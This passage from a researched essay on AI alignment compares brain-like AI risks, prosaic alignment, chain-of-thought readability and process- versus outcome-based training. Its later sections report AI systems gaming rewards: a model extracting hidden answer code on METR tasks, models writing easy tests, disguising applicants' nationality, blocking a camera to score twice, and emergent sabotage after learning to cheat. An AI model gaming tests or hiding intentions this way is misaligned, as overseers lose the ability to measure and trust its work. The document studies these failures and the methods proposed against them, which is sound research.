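A related objection is that language models will discover the new method themselves, so that it arrives as part of continuous progress. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines or software libraries. He adds that he would not much care if he were wrong, because the danger begins after the discovery, whoever makes it. But who makes it could matter. If the discovery took thousands of expensive AI agents, a frontier developer would probably make it first, and governments and safety researchers already watch such companies.

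He answers the suggestion that the new method would be just another form of machine learning by arguing that such forms differ enormously. The 2020 research on scaling laws found that transformers and the older networks they replaced benefit differently from extra computing power. A bigger change in the algorithm could completely invalidate today's cost forecasts and the lessons learned from aligning today's systems.

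The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who expects a new method to arrive gradually. Developers would first have a weak, inefficient version and would probably combine it with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would use a large computing cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. The commenter also argued that a simple core does not guarantee fast progress. They thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet such models took years of work to reach their present state.

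The commenter also disputed the lesson drawn from AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and many made good use of human heuristics and examples. The commenter estimated that each tenfold increase in computing moved AlphaZero up by 2 to 4 standard deviations among human players. At that rate, going from skilled (2 standard deviations above the median) to strongly superhuman (about 7.5) would take 30 to 300 times more computing. In general, the commenter expected a smaller gain around the level of the best humans, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate held over the whole range, developers would need nearly 40,000 times more computing and could not cross the range in a few weeks.

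Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm might combine, say, twenty ideas. Researchers with only a few of them would have a weak or very expensive system for some time. Byrnes answered that a partial version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would find it impressive until it was almost complete. He also thought adding more imitation would hinder a brain-like learner. A third commenter partly supported him with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it in useful stages, but someone copying a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

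This view depends largely on whether developers can usefully combine the new method with the old one. If they can, the new method will probably appear early in ordinary products, and others will have time to study it.

### What he has said since agents improved

Agents built on language models have become much better at long tasks since June 2025, especially in programming. In February 2026 Byrnes said that he had never held a firm view on how far they would go, but supposed that their power would have surprised him. He no longer says that language models will "plateau", since chess programs also keep getting better at chess. He now claims that they will always lag behind the brain at building new concepts on top of other new concepts over long periods.

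He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new training data, and doubts that they would invent science and technology as humanity did. A model can keep a new idea in the text it is working on, but most of its knowledge is in its weights. He expects that a model that retrained itself on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and gradually become less capable.

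His later essay, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), disputes the suggestion that outcome-based training has already turned language models into a different kind of AI. In pre-training a model learns something from every token, while a reward only scores a whole attempt. He calculates that outcome-based training might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of the computing. He also takes the readability of today's chains of thought as a sign that imitation still dominates.

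Byrnes argues that outcome-based training makes such a visible difference because it makes a model more reliable at steps it could already take. Suppose a problem needs twenty correct steps in a row. If the model gets each one right 10% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is 1 in 10²⁰. If training raises the figure for each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. The model seems to have gained a new ability, although it could already get each step right some of the time.

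A commenter replied that a small amount of information can matter a great deal. What a particular bakery sells doesn't affect alignment, but a model's goals do, and reward might change those goals with very little information. The result could be a mostly human character with some ruthless habits, or the reverse. Byrnes called this "a very reasonable stance". The 0.01% figure is therefore poor evidence of how much outcome-based training has changed what language models are inclined to do.

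He is confident that language models will never wipe out humanity, advance science by centuries and colonise the galaxy. He is less sure whether they could wipe out humanity but be unable to survive afterwards, though he leans towards no. He wants much more work on the risks of language models, but still believes the other kind of AI is the more likely and more neglected danger.

Byrnes's position is now harder to test than it was in 2025. Language models can do more and more of what people have already documented, which is consistent with his view. He makes a similar point about their recent results in mathematics, which specialists can quickly understand using concepts they already have. By contrast, AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human thinking about chess and Go within 72 hours of training. Only a language model that built up a large body of new ideas over a long time would count as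 evidence against his view.

### The people trying to build it

David Silver, who played a central part in creating AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, is now trying to build something close to what Byrnes fears. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published an essay on what they called the "Era of Experience". They wanted AI to move away from training on human knowledge and learn from its own experience, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Their agents would use *world models*, internal simulations that predict what an action will do, and would keep adapting for months or years. They expected such experience eventually to far outpace the human data behind today's systems, as The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports.

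Silver and Byrnes agree that imitating people limits what AI can achieve. Silver sees this as a reason to abandon imitation. Byrnes's general argument implies that abandoning it would also remove the main reason today's models behave decently, and that nobody yet has a reward function to replace it.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) gives its value in April 2026 as $5.1 billion and calls the investment Europe's largest ever seed round. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, call the planned system a "superlearner" and describe its training as "No pre-training. No imitation." Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026) reported in September that the company had hired six senior people. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the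 first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

The company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, not a gaming card, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). This fits the critics' expectation that early versions will need large clusters, but it is weak evidence because a company with a billion dollars would probably buy plenty of computing power anyway.

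Ineffable has no product. FutureSearch forecasts a 23% chance that the company will have produced no result by the end of 2028. It considers games or simulated environments the most likely area for a first result, at 33%, followed by mathematics at 18%. Software agents, where language models are strongest, get only 10%. Byrnes would predict this slow start for a method on its way to superintelligence, but a method that did not work would also start slowly, so the slow start does little to support either view.

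Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also considers catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation and also sees continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces.

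*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* reports that Silver plans to address safety by developing his agents inside simulations, where his team can see how they treat others, including less intelligent ones. Byrnes's reasoning suggests that the results will be hard to interpret, because an agent that cares about others and an agent that has merely learned that good behaviour is rewarded may act alike in a simulation. Simulations could still expose cruder failures and let researchers compare reward functions on systems too weak to do damage. Byrnes wants such test procedures to be ready in advance. By his estimates, there may be little time to use them, because he does not rule out a single training run that takes a system from unimpressive to superhuman.

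## The view that safer methods can keep pace

Some researchers think powerful AI will come from methods already in use, so its problems will appear while there is time to fix them. They also say that safety techniques often make systems useful enough to justify the extra effort, and some hope to influence which methods developers find first. Byrnes instead expects the dangerous kind of AI to come from a method that does not exist yet, which leaves safety researchers little to practise on.

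### Preparing for methods that already exist

In November 2016, Paul Christiano argued that *prosaic alignment* should be the largest focus of alignment research. He defined *prosaic AI* as a system that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and prosaic alignment is the work of making such a system safe. He claimed only a more than 10% chance that someone would build one, but he thought that was enough to justify the focus. Powerful AI is more likely to be prosaic if it comes soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later.

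He also argued that researchers lose little by starting before they know the details. Most alignment proposals of the time did not depend on the exact architecture or training tricks. Even if every possible method needed a completely different safety technique, the loss would be limited. If the most likely method had a 25% chance of being the one that matters, a researcher who bet on it would do useful work one time in four, so knowing the answer in advance would make the researcher at most four times as effective. In general, the limit on this gain is one divided by the probability of the most likely method.

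This is an average, and Christiano agreed in a discussion of the argument that an unlucky bet could achieve far less. The limit also rises quickly as the number of possible methods grows, reaching 20 if the likeliest method has a 5% chance. The argument does not help against Byrnes's view, since people cannot bet on a method that nobody can yet describe.

Christiano did not think prosaic AI would be safe by default. He expected superhuman versions to use reinforcement learning, and he knew of no method that developers could implement to make such a system pursue human values. Developers could agree to keep their systems under close control, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. If the alignment problem had no solution, he wanted researchers to find that out early, because coordination would then be the only protection.

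### Kokotajlo's dilemma

In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (December 2019), Kokotajlo asked whether a safe version of a prosaic method could compete with the unsafe one. He conjectured that the strongest AI would need the best algorithms, training objective, and data or environments, and that a system lacking any of these would fall well behind. The leading safety proposals changed the objective and the data. In *debate*, for instance, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

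Developers using such a proposal could train a system from scratch to debate, but it would be weaker than its rivals. Or they could build the strongest system possible by any means and then retrain it to debate. Kokotajlo's example of the strongest system was a population of huge neural networks that evolve by playing many video games, reaching the level of a dog, then a chimpanzee, then a person with an IQ of 80. By then the system might have goals of its own, and the retraining might teach it only to hide them. To stay competitive, safety researchers would have to create a misaligned system on purpose and hope to repair it.

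Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that proposals like debate assume language modelling (training to predict text) is enough on its own. In his view, language contains enough structure to teach a system all the high-level thinking anyone could want. It does not teach fine motor control, but that hardly matters if the first highly advanced system's main job is to help build the next one. Hubinger thought the assumption was probably right, but said its supporters should state it more openly.

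Christiano doubted that learning to predict human text would be enough to compete. As a third option, he proposed training the strong system and a question-answering system together, so that the second always has all the knowledge the first has. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano said it probably would, provided that a network that can do both is only slightly larger than one that just plays, and that training can find it in only slightly more time. He thought both conditions were likely to hold, but called them empirical questions.

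Developers fared better than the dilemma suggested. They took the second option, building the strongest pre-trained model they could and then retraining it as an assistant. But that model had learned to continue human text, which made it a much safer starting point than a population of game-players competing to survive. Kokotajlo later added a note that pre-trained models are probably not agents with goals, and that he had doubted this more than he should have.

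Language modelling alone did not stay competitive, however, and developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter, John Maxwell, argued that reinforcement learning was probably the inferior approach because it had so few commercial uses. Kokotajlo's reply, which has held up better, was that the same reasoning would have favoured hand-written symbolic programs over neural networks twenty years earlier.

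The record therefore supports Christiano's forecast more than it supports the hope attached to it. AI has advanced mostly through familiar methods, which counts against Byrnes so far. But a familiar method can still be harder to align than the one it replaces, and reinforcement learning was the method that worried Christiano in 2016. Continuity gives safety researchers something to work on in advance, but it does not ensure that they finish in time.

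### Safety techniques that make a better product

The best example of a negative alignment tax is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method that turned language models into assistants. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a model fresh from pre-training completes text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may add more questions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in three steps. First, people wrote roughly 13,000 example answers for the model to imitate. People then ranked alternative answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

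*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares GPT-3 with models that OpenAI tuned at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The tuned models kept GPT-3's architecture, so the differences came from the tuning. Raters preferred even the smallest tuned model to the largest GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, so this simple change closed about two fifths of the gap to an even split. Raters judged answers to the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers send, so the result shows that tuning made a small model more useful for such work, but not that it knew as much as the large one.

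Every leading developer then adopted the technique, including some with little interest in long-term risk. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) treats this as evidence against the usual view that safety puts developers at a disadvantage. Its ideal is a technique that removes the danger and improves performance so clearly that no competitor could do without it. The essay also cites a 2022 Anthropic finding that preference training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable, but that this loss shrank as models grew and became a gain in large ones.

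One commenter on the essay replied that the gain came from the "helpful" half of the training. If raters had ignored harmlessness and rewarded only useful answers, the model would probably have been even more capable, and users often complain about refusals. Another pointed out that even when alignment improves a model, it still carries a cost if the company could get more performance by spending the money elsewhere.

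A third commenter distinguished two meanings of "alignment tax". One is how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average, which RLHF suggests can be negative. The other is how much harder it is to build a safe and very powerful AI than a dangerous one, which can be large even when the first is negative. The essay's supporters accepted the distinction and replied that a technique that also moved developers towards safe AI would be worth finding.

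The same distinction matters when choosing between methods. RLHF works on many kinds of model, so a developer could use it with both the readable method A and the opaque method B from the invented case. If it made both equally more useful, B would still cost $200 million less. A negative tax helps the safer method compete only if the safety technique that produces it works less well, or not at all, with the other method.

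### Whether chain of thought was luck

Chain of thought comes closer to meeting that condition, because a model performs better by writing out its reasoning, which people can read. Developers adopted it for performance. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano recalls that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. It spread slowly at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well.

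Christiano arguably foresaw this. In 2016 he sketched a plan in which models trained on human feedback would solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and splitting tasks into parts. But no safety researcher arranged for the useful technique to be readable. It was readable because transformers need to write things down and were pre-trained on human text. From a safety standpoint this was luck, and the technique will stay readable only as long as both conditions hold.

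RLHF was lucky in a different way. Safety researchers developed it deliberately, and customers naturally like an assistant that does what they ask. It is less certain how far that luck extends, because raters can reward only what they can judge. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano lists two problems he had expected since 2015: people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an action, and a system could do serious damage before anyone could correct it. He saw RLHF as the first step towards techniques such as debate, which would help people judge work that is too difficult for them.

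A tax that is negative today could therefore turn positive as systems improve. Anthropic found that the tax fell as models grew, which is evidence against this, but raters could still check those models' work. Once raters cannot tell a good answer from a merely plausible one, they need more time, more expert help or AI assistants, which makes preference training more expensive when it matters most.

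Readable reasoning may also become less useful for oversight. Christiano expected that, for questions of any fixed difficulty, a model's written reasoning would become a less faithful account of how it reached the answer, because stronger models could solve such questions in a single pass. He also expected the gap between immediate answers and reasoned ones to keep widening. If he is right on both points, written reasoning will remain informative on the hardest tasks a model can do but become less informative on easier ones. It would then still be useful for oversight, provided the dangerous tasks are among the hard ones.

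### Advancing the safer methods first

Researchers might try to help safer methods keep pace instead of relying on luck. *Differential technological development*, an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that add to it. For AI, this means making more alignable methods competitive before a riskier one has attracted money and customers. This corresponds to one of Christiano's two ways of reducing the alignment tax. *ai alignment landscape*, which presents his 2019 map of the field, shows his own work focusing on systems that learn rather than those that rely mainly on planning or deduction.

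Christiano's 2023 essay gives the fullest example. It concerns agents made from language models, such as AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to choose and carry out the next step towards a goal. He called such agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems", for these reasons:

- At each step the model does something that a person would approve of as a way of reaching the goal, so nobody has to reduce the goal to a measurable score that the system could exploit.
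- The system reaches a given level of ability using weaker individual models, and he thought a weaker model less likely to hide a goal of its own.
- People can see how the parts fit together and can intervene between them.

Speeding up any kind of AI also leaves safety researchers less time. Christiano estimated that speeding up progress on agents by one day would give back about half a day later, because the easy improvements would already have been made. He valued a day when AI is very powerful at about two days now, so the half day recovered would offset the day lost. His range for the time recovered was zero to 0.9 days, which puts the net result between a loss of one day and a gain of 0.8 days. He judged that the safety advantages of agents made the total slightly positive.

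Even so, he strongly discouraged safety researchers from working to improve agents. Companies were already looking for the same improvements, so a few more people would change little. He supported publishing what agents could and could not do, mainly because this would help companies and governments take the risks seriously.

Steering is thus worth most when a safer method and a riskier one are close competitors. In the invented case, the cost of method A would have to fall from $300 million to about $100 million to match B, while B's users kept improving B. A modest research effort is unlikely to achieve that, but it might well be enough if the difference were $20 million. If A were already cheaper, it would outcompete B without help.

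### Whether effort can change what developers find

Safety researchers affected AI development by building RLHF, but they disagree about how much. Christiano says he began the work at OpenAI in 2017 because most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. An early attempt with language models that year did not look good enough to scale up, and a larger team finished its first version in 2019. He believes someone would have developed the technique sooner or later. His "wild guess" is that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

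Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was far larger. He attributed most of the success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to RLHF, and estimated its effect on the AI race at about $10 billion of extra investment. Anthropic was the only other company with its own RLHF system, and it had many of the same people. Christiano answered that training on good example conversations would have worked almost as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good the models were.

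The disagreement is awkward for supporters of steering. If developers would soon have found RLHF anyway, the researchers who built it did little harm by speeding up AI, but they also had little power over its direction. If the researchers brought RLHF forward by years, they had that power, but they also share responsibility for the race that followed. Habryka complained that people had defended the work by claiming both that it did little to speed up AI and that it helped steer it.

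The history of chain of thought suggests that simple ideas are hard to control, since anyone with access to GPT-3 could try it by typing a different prompt. Fewer people can discover a new architecture that needs a training run costing millions, so a few well-placed researchers have more influence over it, but they still can't keep a good idea hidden for long. Christiano considered it unrealistic to hope that nobody would use a method because nobody had thought of it.

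People who want to steer AI development toward safer methods also have to judge which methods are safer before they have much evidence. Habryka and Christiano disagreed about this too. Habryka expected the quickest route to capable agents to be reinforcement learning on whole tasks in complicated environments. The resulting agents would still be called language-model agents, but he thought this was "among the worst ways" for AI to develop if people wanted to align it. Christiano expected such training to add little, probably less than RLHF had. Another commenter thought hand-assembled agents would at least come first, because whole-task training is expensive. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft decently, already used a control program written around a language model.

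Both men were partly right. Training on whole tasks became a major source of progress, as Habryka predicted, and the advantage of reasoning over immediate answers grew, as Christiano predicted. Promoting language-model agents in 2023 because people could follow their steps would also have helped create the products that developers now train based on results.

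## How training on outcomes displaced step-by-step supervision

Before developers began training reasoning models on outcomes, safety researchers preferred process-based training, which rewards each sound step of a model's written reasoning. It did well in experiments in 2022 and 2023. But DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 and the best documented of the early reasoning models, learned to reason from rewards for correct final answers. Its developers had tried rewarding the steps and abandoned that approach.

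### One sum marked in two ways

A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through a false step, and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to find how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

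Outcome-based training rewards the whole solution, including the nonsense about days, because the 12 matches a stored answer. In process-based training, a marker accepts the first step and rejects the second. The table adds two invented solutions for comparison.

| Solution | Final answer | Outcome-based reward | Process-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps sound | 12 | 1 | 1 for each step |
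| Second step is nonsense | 12 | 1 | 1, then 0 |
| Second step has a slip (6 × 2 = 14) | 14 | 0 | 1, then 0 |

Grading each step of a solution gives more information than grading only the final answer, because it shows where the solution went wrong. But a person has to read the steps, while a program can check the final answer with very little compute.

### Why judging the steps looked safer

Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, thought that rewarding steps would favour reasoning that people can follow, whereas rewarding results favours whatever succeeds.

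They also thought step-by-step supervision would give a model less reason to tamper with its own score. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Developers could penalise the nudging they noticed, but the assistant could still gain from any they missed. If people instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their tastes adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it.

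The drawback of step-by-step supervision is that the judge has to understand the work. A developer can reward a chip design for using little power without knowing how to design chips, but only an expert can judge each design decision. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommended outcome-based training where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based training elsewhere. They also cautioned that a model's written steps may not match its internal computation.

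### What the comparisons found

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model and a set of primary-school word problems. The process-based version learned to imitate human-written solutions. The outcome-based version started from five worked examples. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, learned from those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle.

The process-based version got 22.3% of the test problems wrong, about the same as the outcome-based version's 23.5%. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each and found mistakes in 11.4% of the process-based version's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-based version's. The markers often disagreed, so these figures are rough. The rates are 4.8% and 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both markers saw it, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one marker is enough.

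Outcome-based training thus achieved nearly the same accuracy with far less human effort, but more of its correct answers rested on bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues reduced these errors with a reward model, which they trained to score solutions using only final-answer labels. Its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that spotting a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model for training, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, although nobody had marked any steps for it.

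They warned that mathematics makes outcome-based training look good, because bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer there. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For instance, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, including Jan Leike, used harder problems and a stronger model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems, then trained a reward model based on GPT-4 to predict the labels. The reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right, so a ten-step solution with a 95% chance at every step would score about 60%. For each test problem, another model wrote many solutions and the researchers picked the highest-scoring one.

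This method solved 78.2% of the test problems, clearly more than a reward model trained on final answers, and its advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9%, against 63.8% for the final-answer model. The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical data, and judging the steps again did better.

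The experiment used the scores only to choose among the model's solutions, not to train the model, an omission that mattered later. Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning a natural next step but deliberately left it out. Choosing among finished answers puts little optimization pressure on a reward model, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly changes the model writing the solutions towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake.

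### The switch to final answers

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The model wrote a long chain of thought before it answered, and OpenAI credited reinforcement learning for this ability without publishing the full training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months later, published its weights, and explained its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from a model that had only been pre-trained, with no human examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers or code that passed its tests, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The training algorithm then scored each solution relative to its group as (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

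If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and every solution has the right format, the average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The quality of the reasoning has no direct effect on the score. If the model gets all 16 right or all 16 wrong, it learns nothing from the question, so developers need questions of suitable difficulty as well as a reliable way to check the answers.

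On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek's V3, built from the same pre-trained model with conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, and OpenAI's o1 79.2%. Earlier AIME questions may have leaked into the training data, but on the 2025 questions, which appeared later, R1 still scored 75%, compared with 80% for o1 and 22% for V3.

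DeepSeek put the cost of this training at $294,000, excluding the pre-trained model and earlier experiments. The method also needed a strong model to start from. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, which may help explain why the method did not take over sooner.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning rewards for steps. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Their correctness is also hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the system in training learns to earn the reward without doing the task. Retraining the scorer to prevent this would take more computing power and complicate training. DeepSeek agreed with Lightman and colleagues' finding that such scorers are good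 at choosing among finished answers, and said that its own failure did not prove that the approach cannot work.

The last of these reasons reverses part of the safety argument, because researchers had hoped that judging steps would leave less room for cheating. In mathematics, DeepSeek found it safer to have a simple program check the answer than to have a neural network judge the reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained against step scorers can exploit the scorers' quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the same problem and proposes replacing the scorer with a program that checks each step against declared rules.

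Other developers soon released reasoning models too. Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of one in November 2024, Google released an experimental one in December, and Anthropic released its first in February 2025. Google and Anthropic disclosed less about their training than DeepSeek did, so it is less clear exactly how they rewarded their models.

Copying a strong model's reasoning was easier still. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, without any reinforcement learning. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size that went through the full outcome-based training scored 47.0%. A company with access to a strong model's reasoning could therefore skip the expensive reinforcement learning.

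### Cheating for the reward

R1's developers saw reward hacking when they trained it to be a better assistant, using a reward model that predicted which answers people would find helpful. As training went on, the reward rose while R1 got worse at competitive programming. They therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. For tasks such as writing, which no program can grade, they relied mainly on human examples. *DeepSeek-R1* calls extending pure outcome training to such tasks an open challenge.

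Reward hacking became a bigger problem as models became more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that it is no longer a collection of separate bugs, because large models can reason about how their developers evaluate them.

Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that learning to cheat can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, neither of which the training had rewarded. Safety training with ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

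The researchers chose tasks that allowed cheating and told the model how to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. It does support the commenter's claim to Byrnes that reward might change a model's goals with very little information.

By June 2026 cheating was frequent enough to spoil a leading test of AI ability. METR (2026), a research organisation, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. On METR's standard test setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected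 answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and it judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. But alignability partly means being able to check a system, and the cheating made even the model's ability hard to check.

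METR did not trace the cheating to outcome-based training, and it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. But the link is plausible, because a reward for passing tests strengthens any trick that passes them. METR found it reassuring that the model cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported the misconduct, which suggests the company would notice worse tendencies too. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

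### Evidence on the other side

Outcome-based training also produced far more reasoning that people can read than earlier methods did. Nobody taught R1-Zero to write long chains of thought, but its answers grew longer throughout training because longer reasoning solved more problems. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens in total, so someone overseeing R1 has more than ten times as much text to examine.

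R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Without the reward, the smaller model's language mixing grew worse as training continued, which fits the concern of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that strong pressure to be useful makes a chain of thought less readable. DeepSeek accepted a small alignment tax to stop the mixing, mainly because people prefer text they can read.

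The language reward keeps the text in one language but does not make it a faithful account of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek also applied its safety reward to the whole response, including the reasoning, which is close to the practice METR praised OpenAI for avoiding. This may remove harmful content from the reasoning, but it also gives the model an incentive to write what scores well.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce cheating without returning to human markers. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how a model's weights change in training runs with and without cheating. The main directions of change shifted much more in the runs with cheating. Restricting the updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed the cheating but did not prevent it, and better preserved the model's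 performance on mathematics problems. The technique seems to have few drawbacks and may even be a net benefit.

Anthropic's study found that when researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but no longer behaved badly elsewhere. This suggests that the wider misbehavior came partly from the model learning to do something it took to be wrong. Because the model still cheats, developers who want working code still need better tests.

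Outcome rewards might even make step-by-step checking easier. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges whether solutions are correct and is rewarded only for the right verdict. As its verdicts improve, the reasoning it writes before them also gets better at identifying faulty steps. The method builds on the same kind of link that Uesato and colleagues noticed in 2022 and has the same limitation, since it works best where faulty steps lead to wrong results.

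### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*), a more ambitious proposal from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), tries to recover the safety benefits of step-by-step judgement by changing what the model learns from later events. They point out that rewarding each step is not enough if training still credits earlier steps with later rewards, because a model can then use an innocent-looking step to prepare a later cheat.

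In the main MONA experiment, a model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. For example, if thorough and easy tests each earn 0.9 for being valid, and the code then earns 0.6 against the thorough tests and 1.0 against the easy ones, the total reward is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains on this total, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only with an overseer's rating of the tests at that point. Both kinds of test then earn 0.9, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier.

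Farquhar and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with ordinary training and with MONA, ten times each. With ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests and earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward and wrote better code, although both methods used the same feedback. In a second experiment on loan decisions, ordinary training taught the model to pass on applicants' nationality in disguised form, while MONA did not. In a simple simulated world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole, the agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera that counted the boxes so that it could score twice.

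MONA cannot prevent a cheat that takes only one step, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. It also fails if the overseer's approval depends on what actually happens next. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model completed the task, the cheating came back.

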